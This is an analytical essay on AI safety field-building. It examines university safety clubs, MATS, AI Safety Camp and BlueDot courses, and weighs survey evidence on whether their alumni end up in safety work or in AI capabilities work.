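Most safety clubs centre on a reading course, which organisers usually call a fellowship. Six to eight students meet every week for about seven weeks, often over a free dinner, and discuss how advanced AI might cause serious harm and what could prevent it. Many clubs borrow their syllabus from BlueDot Impact. Students who want to continue can join a programming course, a research project or a retreat, and organisers encourage the keenest to apply to outside programmes such as MATS. Gabriel Mukobi, who announced Stanford's club in 2022, drew his plan as a tree, with a broad group of students as the soil and the most promising ones rising through the trunk.

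Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has funded many of these clubs. In July 2023 Anchorage Daily News reported that Open Philanthropy's new fellowship could pay an undergraduate organiser up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 towards health insurance and up to $100,000 a year for group expenses. Some clubs run on much less. The founders of the University of British Columbia (UBC) group spent most of their Open Philanthropy money on food, at 10 to 13 Canadian dollars a meal. Even that was unusual at UBC, where most clubs have very little funding.

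Grants protect the clubs from the pressure to enrol students that shaped the curriculum at California's adult schools. But according to Anchorage Daily News, the funder, Open Philanthropy, wanted young people to join the top AI companies and push for change from inside, and the clubs helped members find jobs at AI start-ups as well as at safety nonprofits. A graduate who joined a frontier laboratory could therefore meet the funder's goal, though critics would count that person as a loss.

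### What students want from a club

General AI clubs can grow quickly. Syracuse University's *Students Unite Around AI By Bringing Diverse Voices to Technology’s Future* (2026) describes United AI, a club that started with 10 people and within a year had more than 100 members from every school in the university. One founder, a civil engineering student, thought AI could help people in every subject and job.

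A safety club has less to offer an ambitious student. Yixiong and Parv, who help run the AI Safety Initiative at Georgia Tech, write in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that it is hard to get students to give time to a cause without promising them something, "usually vast amounts of money after graduation". Computer science students there have plenty of better-paid options.

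Most organisers reject advertising a safety club as something else. At a workshop for safety clubs, nine organisers agreed that advertising should explicitly mention catastrophic risk, with half a vote against. But only 3.5 votes favoured being as truthful as possible even if that meant sounding "doomy", with 8 against. Mukobi's email to Stanford students warned of human extinction but also described a possible world without disease or poverty.

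The same organisers all favoured working with the general AI club on their campus, for example by suggesting a safety paper for its reading group. They were more careful about sharing an introductory course with a club whose focus was very different, because this could dilute their own focus. Most also wanted to reject at least half of their course applicants. Such selectivity may limit drift, as it seems to have done at the selective colleges Jaquette studied, but it is only possible for a club with many more applicants than places.

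### Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative

Gaurav Sett founded the Georgia Tech group in 2022. In the 2024–25 academic year, it received more than 160 applications for its introductory course and ran 16 groups of six to eight students, so roughly 100 to 130 people took part. Yixiong and Parv estimate that over 90% of organisers and engaged members had taken the course, but that fewer than 20% of those who took it became engaged members. The course therefore produced at most about 25 engaged members that year. The other hundred or so participants also spent six weeks learning why AI might soon become very powerful, but the organisers give no figures on what they did next.

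The group also recruited students at Georgia Tech's main AI hackathon, where it ran a track on testing language models. Anthropic and Apart Research, a safety organisation, supported the track. About half of those who submitted a project to it later took the introductory course or became engaged members. This is a promising way to reach a general AI audience, because the safety club chose the topic and did not have to change its programme. However, Yixiong and Parv do not say how many people submitted projects, and students who picked the safety track may already have been interested in safety.

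For 2025–26 the organisers planned to advertise less to undergraduates and put more effort into reaching graduate students, many of whom could move into safety by changing their research topic. They still thought first-year students were worth reaching, because many had not yet decided what they wanted to do. In April 2026 Georgia Tech reported more than 70 course participants each semester, slightly more over a full year than in 2024–25. Members had also published 13 papers at leading conferences in two years.

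The university says the group's alumni have worked at Anthropic, RAND, the UK AI Security Institute, the testing organisation METR and the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Of these, only Anthropic builds frontier models. But this is a list of notable employers without numbers, and it doesn't show whether the alumni at Anthropic work on safety.

The group's research shows signs of a milder drift. The group had long struggled to find mentors, since no professors at Georgia Tech were actively interested in AI safety, and in 2025 it began trying out faculty members from other fields. Ishan Khire, who joined as a first-year student looking for a way into AI safety, used connections he made in the group to start research on predicting proteins' three-dimensional structure. That work may be valuable and is unlikely to make frontier models more dangerous, but it isn't safety research. Glenn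 Matlin, a doctoral student who went from the group's course to MATS, calls the group "a third lab" and recruits undergraduates there for his own projects. Members' research topics depend partly on which researchers seek their help.

### A broad start at British Columbia

In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh describe how two final-year students founded a club at UBC in 2024, hoping to get one to three students excited about AI safety. In the first academic year, about 50 people took part in the club's programmes, more than 150 joined its online chat, and the leadership team grew to 12.

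Some of this interest came from defining the subject broadly. The founders cared most about catastrophic risks but also welcomed people concerned about bias, misinformation and deepfakes. Members who worried about extinction were soon outnumbered, mostly by people who wanted to talk about harms AI was already causing. Lucy and Josh call the result a "tug-of-war". They later focused the programmes on extreme risks, though they weren't sure how members felt about it, and they advise other founders to start small, establish the focus and then expand.

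Their experience supports the claim that newcomers can change what a group talks about, but not the claim that broadening supplies staff to AI companies, because a student who joins over concerns about discrimination or deepfakes is unlikely to go on to join a team that trains larger models. Evenings on building AI products would have attracted mostly different students.

The UBC club also surveyed career plans before and after a course, which is rare among student clubs. At the first and last sessions of the autumn term's technical introduction, participants rated from 1 to 5 their agreement with a statement that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The average rose from 3.41 among 22 people to 3.69 among 16, and the median was 3.5 both times.

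Even this small rise may not mean that anyone changed their mind. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can compare each person's two ratings. If the six people missing from the final session had averaged about 2.7 at the start, their absence would explain the whole increase. Josh, who had expected arguments about AI risk to redirect many careers, concluded that the effect was probably modest.

Josh knew of about seven former participants working in AI safety, and guessed that the group had helped cause some of those choices. He suggested there weren't more because safety jobs were scarce and competitive, Vancouver had no major safety organisation, and some students faced family pressure or needed a secure income. When the group offered short research projects, almost nobody took part. Lucy and Josh concluded that running a university group "doesn't reliably change students' career plans".

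If that is true, it weakens both sides of the dispute. A course that hardly changes anyone's intention to work on safety may not push many people towards capabilities work either. However, the survey had no question about ordinary AI jobs, so a student could have left the course more interested in both those jobs and safety work.

### Three separate clubs at Yale

Several student clubs at Yale cover different parts of AI. Yale Daily News' *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms* compares three of them in autumn 2025.

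| | Yale AI Alignment | Yale AI Association | Yale AI Policy Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Long-term risks | Technical projects | Ethics and governance |
| Main activities | Eight-week safety course, paper readings, dinners | Hackathons and student projects | Six-week policy course, brunches |
| Size | 25 admitted to the course | About 100 active members, 400 on the mailing list | Over 40 admitted to the course, more than 200 subscribers |

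The alignment group received far more applications than it had places, so it could stay small and keep to its subject. Students who wanted to build something could join the association, and those without a technical background could start with the policy group. Because the groups were separate, students didn't have to argue over how to divide one club's calendar between hackathons and seminars on extinction.

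The association's history shows that a general AI club will not always attract many members. By the end of the previous academic year it had only about five, which its co-president blamed on weak leadership and failures of communication and funding. New organisers rebuilt it over the summer. If the alignment group had merged with it a year earlier to reach a larger audience, it would have joined a club close to collapse.

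When the clubs are separate, however, the association's hundred active members, who are the students most likely to build AI systems, can spend four years at Yale without hearing a serious argument about the dangers. Joint projects could help. The policy group was discussing one with the association that would combine the group's knowledge of policy with the association's technical skill. Yale has no merged club to compare with the separate ones, and none of the three clubs has published figures on where its members go to work.

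### Inside Oxford's AI society, and out again

Nobody seems to have documented a safety club turning fully into a general AI club and tracked its members' careers afterward. The closest case is at Oxford, where the change was from general AI to safety.

In January 2022, students at Oxford founded a safety group as part of the university's general AI society. Earlier outreach had gone through effective altruism. *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* reports that advertising to people interested in AI reached a much larger technical audience, and that it was surprisingly easy to interest them in safety without mentioning effective altruism. Between 24 and 73 people came to each of nine talks, and on average 69% of them had a STEM background. Another 65 signed up for a reading course. At least two people who first came across AI safety that spring went on to a summer programming course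 at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Open Philanthropy gave the group £10,540.

The organisers widened the audience while keeping the subject narrow, and this worked well at first. They noticed that people "interested in AI" had less varied opinions, because of who chose to come. They later added a note that their objectives and thinking had changed significantly and that they no longer endorsed everything in the account, but they did not specify which parts.

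*Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, a later organiser's account, describes a club that tried to attract philosophers, social scientists, economists, engineers and theoretical computer scientists all at once, and ended up doing "a mediocre job serving many audiences". Its talks took a lot of work, yet many of the most engaged members would have been just as happy with the social events alone. The quality of the programme suffered, but the organiser does not describe members losing interest in safety or moving into AI companies.

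In summer 2024 the society's safety and governance team left to form an independent group, the Oxford AI Safety Initiative, which concentrates on catastrophic risks. The initiative says Oxford's safety community would benefit from an organisation dedicated to AI safety research and education. The split may mean that a general AI society is most useful to a safety group early on, when few students have heard of the group, and less useful once it can attract an audience by itself. But the initiative gives no attendance figures from before and after the split. It also does not accuse the society of leading students into capabilities work.

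### New names, shared events and a hub in San Francisco

Other groups have broadened only partly. The Virginia AI Security Initiative, at the University of Virginia, still appears as the Virginia AI Safety Initiative in its website's search-engine description. It says it aims to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and in 2026 it was still recruiting for an "Intro to AI Safety" course. It gives no reason for the new name and no figures on whether more students came. The Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative kept its name but reached a wider audience through a one-day event. *Researchers, policymakers gather to decode the future of AI* (Robey) describes a symposium on AI and society that the club hosted with the university's computing school for more than 150 students, researchers and policymakers.

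Mox, a shared office and events venue that opened in San Francisco in February 2025, brings together the broadest mix of people. Austin explains in *Fundraising for Mox coworking and events in SF* that he wanted to bring effective altruists and AI safety people together with the city's tech scene and AI labs. Shortly before opening, Mox listed start-ups first among the people it was for. Mox was meant to mix these people from the beginning, rather than starting as a narrower group and broadening later.

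By early 2026 Mox had 183 members and had held 377 events in a year. The events included a discussion of AI safety law with a state senator, a conference on AI and animal welfare, and a 300-person hackathon that measured how much AI tools help programmers. Mox also hosted ten safety start-ups in two groups, and one of its private offices went to a company building "a preschool for robots".

Mox supports people who expect AI to transform the world, have a clear idea of what a good outcome would be, and are working on something that credibly advances it. These conditions exclude people with only a casual interest in AI, but not necessarily the founders of a new frontier laboratory, since the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic could have met all three.

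Mox's finances also leave it open to outside pressure. Austin wrote in 2025 that without donations Mox would become more interested in clients who could pay well than in clients who shared its mission. It raised $550,000 that year, against a minimal budget of $1.6 million. In early 2026 it earned about $100,000 a month from memberships, offices and visiting fellowships, and spent about $130,000. Donors then gave another $450,000. Mox wants to keep choosing its office tenants for fit rather than rent. Whether it can will be clearer once it covers its own costs, which it expected to do by the end of 2026. At least one member credits Mox with making a move into AI safety much easier, but Mox has not published how many members moved into or out of safety work.

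### The 2023 survey of career influences

The best-known figure in favour of student groups comes from Coefficient Giving, their main funder. In 2023 it asked 329 people to list the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them options to choose from. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, reports that 82 of them (25%) named a university group, the most common answer. 80,000 Hours was next with 20%, followed by effective altruism conferences with 12%.

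Some individual stories are convincing. Adam Kaufman joined the reading group of Harvard's safety club, made most of his close friends there, and met the head of Redwood Research at one of its retreats. He now works at Redwood and thinks that without the club he would have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do. Gabriel Wu, who later directed the same club and now works on alignment at OpenAI, remembers organisers making sure he applied for things. Bergal, who chose these examples, says they are somewhat cherry-picked.

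The survey is a poor guide to today's safety clubs because its answers mostly reflect events between 2020 and 2022. Safety groups existed on only about 20 campuses by mid-2023, most of them very new, and Bergal notes that many more people entered the field through effective altruism at the time. Many of the 82 were therefore probably thinking of an effective altruism group. Bergal also warns that Coefficient Giving found some respondents through field-building organisations, and that people may have been more likely to mention its grantees because they knew it was running the survey.

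The larger problem for the dispute over broadening is that the survey was not designed to reach people who had left for capabilities work. Suppose two clubs each send ten members into safety work, and one also sends thirty to train more powerful models. A survey of the twenty safety workers would make the clubs look equally good. Employees of AI laboratories took part in the real survey, but the published results do not separate them from other respondents or show what kind of work they did.

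The clubs could gather better evidence from records they probably already have. UBC accepted 32 of the 58 people who applied to its first course, and Georgia Tech and Yale also had more applicants than places. An organiser could look up where accepted and rejected applicants work a few years later, and count jobs at AI companies as carefully as jobs in safety. One club would have too few applicants for a reliable answer, but several dozen clubs could pool their lists. Because accepted applicants may have been keener from the start, the clubs could compare only the borderline applicants.

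## MATS: where the alumni of the largest research fellowship work

Since 2021 MATS has broadened its audience, subjects and name while remaining a safety programme. It has published more about its alumni's careers than the student clubs have. Its several counts covered different people and used different questions, and the share of alumni in capabilities work ranges from 1% to about 9% across them.

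### Ten or twelve weeks with a mentor

MATS began as a programme of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Fellows, formerly called scholars, spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project, usually in Berkeley or London. Their mentors work at frontier laboratories, safety nonprofits, universities and government institutes. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, fellows receive $1,250 a week, housing or a housing allowance, meals, and $2,000 of computing power a week. More than 80% then get a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

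About 157 people attended the first four programmes, which ended in summer 2023. The total had reached 446 when MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme, and 631 by September 2026, so MATS took in more people in that short time than in its first four programmes together. Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, which donors pay. Open Philanthropy gave $1.5 million for the third cohort, and Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research* lists another $3.4 million for the sixth and seventh. MATS therefore doesn't depend on fees, but it has to show donors results, and the share of alumni with safety jobs is one of the first it cites.

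MATS still had "Theory Scholars" in its name in spring 2025. Its research had already moved away from theory by the time it replaced those words with "Transparency and Security". One observer counted five mentors listed under "agency" in a recent round, only two of whom worked on what agency is. The third cohort had about six mentors working on such questions, though MATS was much smaller then. Another critic accused MATS of getting rid of nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems in alignment. Kidd replied that the accusation referred to two people, and that a committee including experts in their field had informed the decision. The critic accepted this, and also called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation they had come across.

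MATS still offers theory as one of seven tracks and still describes its purpose as reducing the risks from unaligned AI. Its change of name seems to have followed a change in its curriculum.

### Filters against the wrong recruits

By 2023 critics were accusing AI safety programmes of "mass movement building", or trying to grow the field too fast. According to a summary MATS wrote that year, critics said the programmes were training more would-be researchers than there were jobs for, encouraging talented people who would end up advancing capabilities, and filling the field with newcomers who were naive or deferred too readily to their mentors.

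Kidd, responding for MATS, took these concerns seriously and described the filters meant to keep the wrong people out. MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth and through safety job boards, chat groups and forums. It paid much less than the typical scholar could earn as an industry intern, though much more than academia did. Scholars also needed to know the material in an introductory AI safety course, and the application asked them to engage seriously with difficult questions about safety.

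Kidd also argued that most scholars would have worked in AI anyway. The typical scholar was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. This argument is convincing for the machine-learning students and less so for the physicists. Moving between areas of AI also matters. A doctoral student who would otherwise have spent a career on medical images becomes much more useful to a frontier laboratory after learning from an Anthropic researcher how to run experiments on language models. In a discussion of the post, Kidd wrote that easy access to mentors at the laboratories might attract aspiring AI researchers who were not mainly trying to reduce AI risk, and that MATS should not accept them.

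One reader thought the worry was out of date, because by then everybody knew to go into AI for money or status. Kidd partly agreed, and said this was one reason MATS had begun advertising its summer 2023 programme on Twitter and on the video channels of Rob Miles, who explains AI safety to a general audience. But he planned to keep selecting people motivated by the risk from AI.

Since then, some of the filters have weakened more than others. MATS now advertises much more broadly. It promoted its summer 2026 programme on a mailing list for language-technology researchers and sponsored The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose notes carried the announcement, addressed to "AI builders". MATS also appears to have dropped the required reading. Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth programmes had to take an online course in safety fundamentals before the fourth but not before the eighth.

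Only the stipend has stayed about the same, going from $4,800 a month in summer 2023 to the $5,000 listed in *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. But low pay is a weaker filter than it used to be. It puts off people who want money now, but someone hoping for a job at a frontier lab can easily accept three months of modest pay for a well-known name on their CV and an introduction to the people who hire.

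MATS added technical filters. After the winter 2023–24 programme, it planned to screen more applicants for software engineering ability. By summer 2026, it was using a mix of reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews that varied by mentor. Kidd's interviewer on the podcast said that applicants effectively need some finished research to get in.

### The 2024 survey

In early to mid 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes what they were doing, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on AI control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if its goals are wrong. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities.

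MATS first published that last figure as 7%, or five people. It then removed two who had finished the programme after the period the survey covered, and two more whose first replies came in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Including the two late respondents would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS objected that this would be misleading, because several other alumni had also replied late and would have to be added too. That is fair, but the count is so small that two more responses can triple the percentage.

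One of the three alumni described their job as working on Anthropic's pretraining team, another as "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic, and the third as working at a business incubator on start-ups meant to boost AI safety. The first job is capabilities work by almost any definition, the second is partly capabilities work, and the third may not be capabilities work.

Non-response matters more than the correction. About 85 alumni did not reply, and those who had left for capabilities work had the least reason to answer a survey from a safety fellowship. The survey can't rule out that one in ten of them had left for capabilities work, which would make the true share about 6%.

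Its categories also don't separate out the group that critics argue about most, alumni with safety jobs at the AI laboratories. Most of them ticked "alignment/control", and some also ticked capabilities, so a critic who thinks that all laboratory staff speed up AI can't recalculate the result on that basis. MATS told a reader who asked about these jobs that it was looking up where every alumnus worked, mostly from public information, and would share the results separately.

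The written answers give a little evidence of what alumni would have done without MATS. One person would probably not have gone into technical research without it, and wasn't sure the change was for the better. Another was about to pause a doctorate to join an alignment team at Anthropic, hoping to do useful safety research but also to learn how a frontier lab does engineering and to build up savings. A third had applied for safety jobs for years and found living on short grants too stressful. All three might have appeared as successes in the survey, but they had reasons that could later lead them into capabilities work.

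MATS also asked alumni who got past the first round of a job application how it had helped them. Of these, 38% said it gave them credentials that employers recognise, and 49% said it improved their research or technical skills, which a pretraining team can use as easily as a safety team can.

### Later counts, and a ratio of eight to one

Since the survey, Kidd and MATS have given several more figures, which are easy to confuse.

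| Figure | Who is covered | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (2024) | 72 survey respondents from the first four programmes | People who said they worked on capabilities |
| About 80% (2025–26) | Alumni who finished before 2025 | People working in AI safety or security |
| 22% (2025) | Alumni, on Kidd's reckoning | People doing safety work at for-profit companies |
| About 2% (2025) | Alumni, on Kidd's estimate | People doing capabilities work at frontier laboratories |
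| 75% (2026) | Alumni, with no cut-off date given | People working in alignment, transparency and security |
| 8 to 1 (2026) | Alumni with either kind of job | Safety jobs for each capabilities job |

Kidd and the mailing-list advertisement applied the 80% figure to alumni from before 2025, but another advertisement for the same programme left out the date and called it "about 80% of alumni". The date matters because many recent fellows are still on extensions or looking for work, so the lower figure of 75% on the website is poor evidence that later cohorts are moving away from safety. The 80% is close to the survey's 78%, which would ease concern about non-response bias in the survey if the 80% came from the promised search of public records, but MATS has not said how it arrived at the number.

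The 22% figure comes from a correction Kidd made in November 2025, in a discussion with the former AIRCS recruiter whose participant had gone to OpenAI. After the recruiter described that case, Kidd replied that he felt better about MATS because few of its alumni did such work, but wrote that 27% were at frontier laboratories. The recruiter said this figure would alarm them. Kidd then explained that the 27% was the share of alumni working on AI safety who were at for-profit companies of any kind. Alumni working on AI safety were 80% of the total, so those at companies made up 22% of all alumni. They include safety staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but also people at small companies that only do safety work.

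Someone who counts every job at a frontier laboratory as capabilities work would add the 22% to Kidd's 2% and get 24%. That overstates the share at frontier laboratories because it includes the small companies, so by Kidd's numbers well under a quarter of alumni had gone to those laboratories in any role.

The eight-to-one ratio is harder to reconcile with the other figures. In a 2026 discussion of whether field-building shortens the time until dangerous AI, a reader used the survey to estimate 3 capabilities workers for every 100 people in safety jobs. Kidd cited newer data that followed alumni over time and showed eight safety jobs for each capabilities job, or more than 12 capabilities jobs for every 100 in safety. If 75% of alumni work in safety, then about 9% work on capabilities, or nearly 60 of the 631. The true number would be lower if the 75% includes independent researchers and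 doctoral students whom Kidd did not count as employed.

Kidd gave no breakdown, so we can't tell why this is so much higher than his estimate of 2% a few months earlier. Most likely, the 2% covered only frontier labs, while the ratio also covers people building AI products elsewhere, many of whom do little to advance the most powerful models. The newer data may also include alumni whom the survey missed.

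In 2023 Kidd thought it very unlikely that MATS would produce between one and five capabilities researchers per cohort. Cohorts then averaged about 39 people, and 9% of 39 is three or four, so if the 9% figure is right, this may well have happened. But he also argued that MATS would be worth running even then, because he values one more safety researcher above several capabilities researchers.

None of these figures shows what the fellows would have done without MATS. Kidd says that MATS tries to accelerate people who are already heading for safety research, not to convert others. In his view, a junior researcher without a place would typically apply for a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. If so, many of the 75% would have tried to work in safety anyway, and some of the 9% would still have gone into capabilities work, perhaps with less skill and fewer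 contacts. This reasoning assumes that fellows arrive committed to safety, but some people who know the programme well doubt that this is still true.

### Who attends now

In the same discussion in November 2025, under his essay arguing that the field undervalues founders, Kidd wrote that MATS had raised its bar with every programme for four years. Oliver Habryka, whose Lightcone Offices had housed some of the early cohorts, found this astonishing. He thought it obvious that the typical participant had been getting worse. By the end of a programme, he wrote, half the fellows "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all". They might be better at machine learning, but he considered them worse contributors to the field than the early participants.

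Kidd thought the claim about half the fellows was wrong, judging from his own experience. He pointed out that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first open round, and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). MATS had accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but 27% for winter 2026. He said that mentors' ratings of fellows, scores on a standard coding test and job placements had all improved.

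But Kidd agreed with part of Habryka's description. He said fellows spent much more time on experiments and less on reading about AI strategy than they had three years before, and that he was glad of it. MATS had organised strategy workshops and reading groups many times, but few people had engaged with them.

The acceptance rates show that far more people want to attend, but Habryka's theory also predicts this, so the rates don't settle much. He thinks that as MATS becomes known as a way into some of the best-paid jobs in the world, more people will apply because of the jobs, and they will get better at looking like what MATS wants. He guessed that mentors' ratings had risen because more mentors were looking only for machine-learning skill. Kidd said this was basically correct, and that most mentors now cared more about whether a fellow could carry out research than about knowledge of strategy,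 which he called "a feature, not a bug".

The best evidence comes from a person who attended both the fourth programme, in summer 2023, and the eighth, in summer 2025, and who called Habryka's claim "sadly somewhat true". Some people in the eighth cohort were not particularly concerned about extinction or seemed never to have thought about it, but most were very concerned. In a poll the attendee ran, a significant minority appeared to have pre-ordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's new book about the danger. The attendee remembered that people deeply absorbed in the subject had been the exception in both cohorts, so early participants may not have been as committed as Habryka recalls. They thought quality had slipped slightly overall. The fourth cohort had included more people who really impressed them, but also more who were very incompetent.

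This is one person's impression of two cohorts, but that person lived and worked with the fellows. It supports a milder version of Habryka's complaint. Some fellows are unconcerned, and they may have become more common, but they are probably not half the programme.

### Why a higher bar can let in less worried people

A programme's technical standards can rise while concern about AI among its participants falls, just because the applicants change. Suppose a hypothetical programme has 40 places and 120 applicants, 90 of whom are seriously worried about AI, and the worried applicants are as good at research as the others. If it picks the best third on skill, it admits 30 worried people and 10 who aren't. Some years later it has 100 places and 2,400 applicants, half of them worried. Picking the top 4% on skill, it admits 50 of each.

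The new fellows are far more skilled than the old ones, and 50 of them are worried, up from 30. But the share who are worried has fallen from 75% to 50%, and a visitor chatting with fellows at lunch will notice the lower share. Kidd and Habryka could both be describing such a programme accurately. Kidd reported that fellows who come up with new research directions had similarly become a smaller fraction of each cohort, though he thought there were more of them in total.

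Another participant in the discussion said the early programmes drew on people who had been interested in safety for years and were waiting for something like MATS. In their view, most of these people have now applied, so each larger cohort has to include more people who discovered the subject recently.

Mentors add to the effect because they choose their own fellows, and a mentor with ten weeks to finish a paper wants someone who can write the code. The paper doesn't depend on whether that person will still care about safety in five years. Fellows have similar incentives, since a finished experiment helps a career more than three months of thinking does. One mentor, who had spent a 2017 internship mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety, found most projects at a recent MATS poster session shallow. This mentor didn't think concern about extinction was very important for technical researchers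 and looked instead for a desire to understand deeply how intelligence works, but saw little of that at MATS either.

How much a fellow's motives matter depends on what happens after the programme. One defender of selecting fellows for technical skill argued that someone indifferent to extinction can still do excellent work against it, for example by building software tools for alignment researchers. In this view, senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out and mainly need capable people. A critic answered that people who enjoy technical work for its own sake can find better-paid and more exciting work at the companies building powerful AI. The critic called "selecting and cultivating motivation" "by far the best steering tool we have", because MATS has no say over its alumni's later jobs.

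The critic has the stronger argument about careers. During the fellowship, the mentor makes sure that the work is about safety, and an indifferent fellow may do it as well as a worried one. Afterwards an employer decides what the work is, and an indifferent fellow has one less reason to turn down a job on a pretraining team. Some worried people take those jobs too, since pretraining staff were among those who signed the July 2026 statement. Recruiting indifferent people also increases both the possible gain and the possible loss. A skilled engineer who had never considered safety and takes a job in it because of MATS is a bigger gain than a committed student who would have taken one anyway.

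The defender later conceded that mentors tend to choose whoever will finish the project, and that MATS could correct for this without losing much technical skill. The invented programme, for example, could fill all 100 places from the top 8% of its 1,200 worried applicants. It is hard to tell who is worried, though. The person who attended twice suggested testing applicants, without internet access or an AI model, on questions such as why a trained system might come to seek power. They also wanted MATS to state on its website that AI could kill everyone, which might put off people who only want MATS on their CV. But ambitious applicants can learn the answers to a test, and people can understand an argument without caring about its conclusion.

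MATS could do much to settle the dispute by publishing alumni jobs by cohort. The 80% figure covers only alumni who finished before 2025, so it leaves out the eighth cohort, which the returning attendee found slightly weaker. If Habryka is right about the incentives, the ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs should be lower for recent cohorts than it was for earlier ones at the same point after finishing.

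In *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement, MATS concedes that its understanding of its own impact is "more qualitative than it should be", though it directs tens of millions of dollars a year. The person it hires will collect data on fellows' careers and estimate how much each additional fellow adds beyond what would have happened otherwise. Kidd has also set out the strongest case he could for choosing some fellows by lottery and comparing them with the applicants who entered the lottery but weren't chosen. With more than twenty applicants for every place, MATS could easily find enough good candidates for both groups.

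## Open courses, camps and other fellowships compared

Between 1% and about 9% of MATS alumni work on capabilities, according to MATS's own counts. Whether that is high depends on the share at programmes that select people differently. If critics of broadening are right, courses that admit almost anyone and courses that mostly teach general engineering should both send a larger share of their alumni into capabilities work than MATS does.

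### Six hundred fellows on LinkedIn

The largest comparison is Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers 647 people who listed at least one of nine fellowships on LinkedIn. About a third had attended MATS, and another third one of four policy or journalism fellowships, such as Tarbell or the one at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Most of the rest had attended ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, or one of three other research programmes.

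Clay found that about 80% were working in AI safety, most of them for nonprofits, but didn't break down the employers any further. Clay produced both figures quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and then judging by eye which jobs counted as safety, and advises readers to treat them as a rough indication. The profiles include people who were still on a fellowship, which would raise the share if Clay counted them as working in safety. When several readers were surprised that the share was so high, Clay replied that MATS had reported much the same for its own alumni, but agreed that it would be surprising if all nine fellowships did as well.

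One reader thought the post had left out the critical question of how many fellows worked at frontier laboratories, in which roles and at which companies. Clay answered with an estimate from the previous summer of 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding anyone explicitly on a safety team. This is an imperfect count of capabilities workers, because it would include a lawyer or policy adviser at a frontier laboratory and miss someone who trains models at another company. The reader asked for a breakdown by company and role, and added that even this would not show what the fellows would have done otherwise.

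The profiles are also incomplete. Clay thought they covered between a third and a half of all alumni, and a commenter pointed out that MATS claimed 446 alumni while Clay had found 218. The commenter suspected that many of the missing people had left AI safety and no longer mentioned MATS, though some senior researchers might have removed it to avoid unwanted messages. Engineers at frontier laboratories might also have dropped it, or kept it because recruiters there recognise the name. If the missing alumni had taken non-safety jobs at the laboratories twice as often as the people Clay found, around 7% of all alumni would have taken such jobs.

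### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people curious about the field into small teams, each with a more experienced research lead, for a project of a few weeks or months. It now runs online and part-time, so people can take part without leaving their jobs. It has been much easier to get into than MATS. A former participant recalled that the 2018 camp accepted about 80% of applicants, although so few people had heard of AI safety then that most applicants were serious about it.

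The camp's organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. Two of Arb's directors had attended the camp, so they left the investigation to a colleague, Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp. Holton looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps and found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety since attending but not before. Eight of the 21 had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field, and Holton counted these as people the camp might have moved into safety research.

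Arb also ran a survey and received 24 replies. Four respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If no non-respondents would have said the same, that is 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. Holton estimated that 5–10% of participants become safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each.

These are estimates of benefits only. Arb Research said it assumed that more safety research is good and that the camp has no negative effects on its participants or the field. The estimates would therefore count a participant who went on to train larger models the same as one who went back to teaching physics. The search for publications would not have shown the difference either, because a paper on making models more powerful is also a paper on AI.

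Most of the alumni jobs on the organisers' list are at small safety groups, with one each at DeepMind and OpenAI. One alumnus moved from software engineering at Google to OpenAI's Superalignment team, though Arb thought the camp had probably played a smaller part in that career. OpenAI has since disbanded that team, so anyone updating the list would need to check what he works on now.

### BlueDot's courses since 2022

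The founders of BlueDot Impact ran an alignment course of readings and weekly discussions in 2022 and offered places to 342 of its 450 applicants. They judged from the applications, which asked about experience and career plans, that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 they looked up all 342 online and sent out a survey, and concluded that 123 (36%) were by then working on it more or less full time.

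Of the 105 newcomers to the field, 85 already wanted a career in safety when they applied. The other 20 had planned something else or had no plans, and BlueDot believed that most of them would not be in the field without the course. Those 20 were nearly 6% of the students, which is close to Holton's estimate for AI Safety Camp. BlueDot's figure is better supported because it knew what students had planned when they applied. But BlueDot did not publish what the remaining 219 students went on to do. Its staff had already looked them up, so counting those who were building more powerful models would have taken little extra work.

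BlueDot's courses have since become much larger and are now for a wider audience. BlueDot Impact says it trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and that more than 10,000 have now taken a course. *AGI Strategy*, the course most people start with, is for newcomers and experts in other fields as well as people heading into safety jobs. BlueDot tells anyone who is unsure to apply anyway, and mentions teachers and lawyers among recent participants.

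According to 80,000 Hours, about 14% of BlueDot's first 7,000 or so participants are in full-time safety roles, compared with 36% for the 2022 course, although the number of people in those roles is eight times as large. The lower share could result from admitting a wider range of people, but it could also result from timing, since the 2022 students had two years to find a job and most of the 7,000 had less. Later participants also face more competition. One safety organisation recently received 670 applications for a single post.

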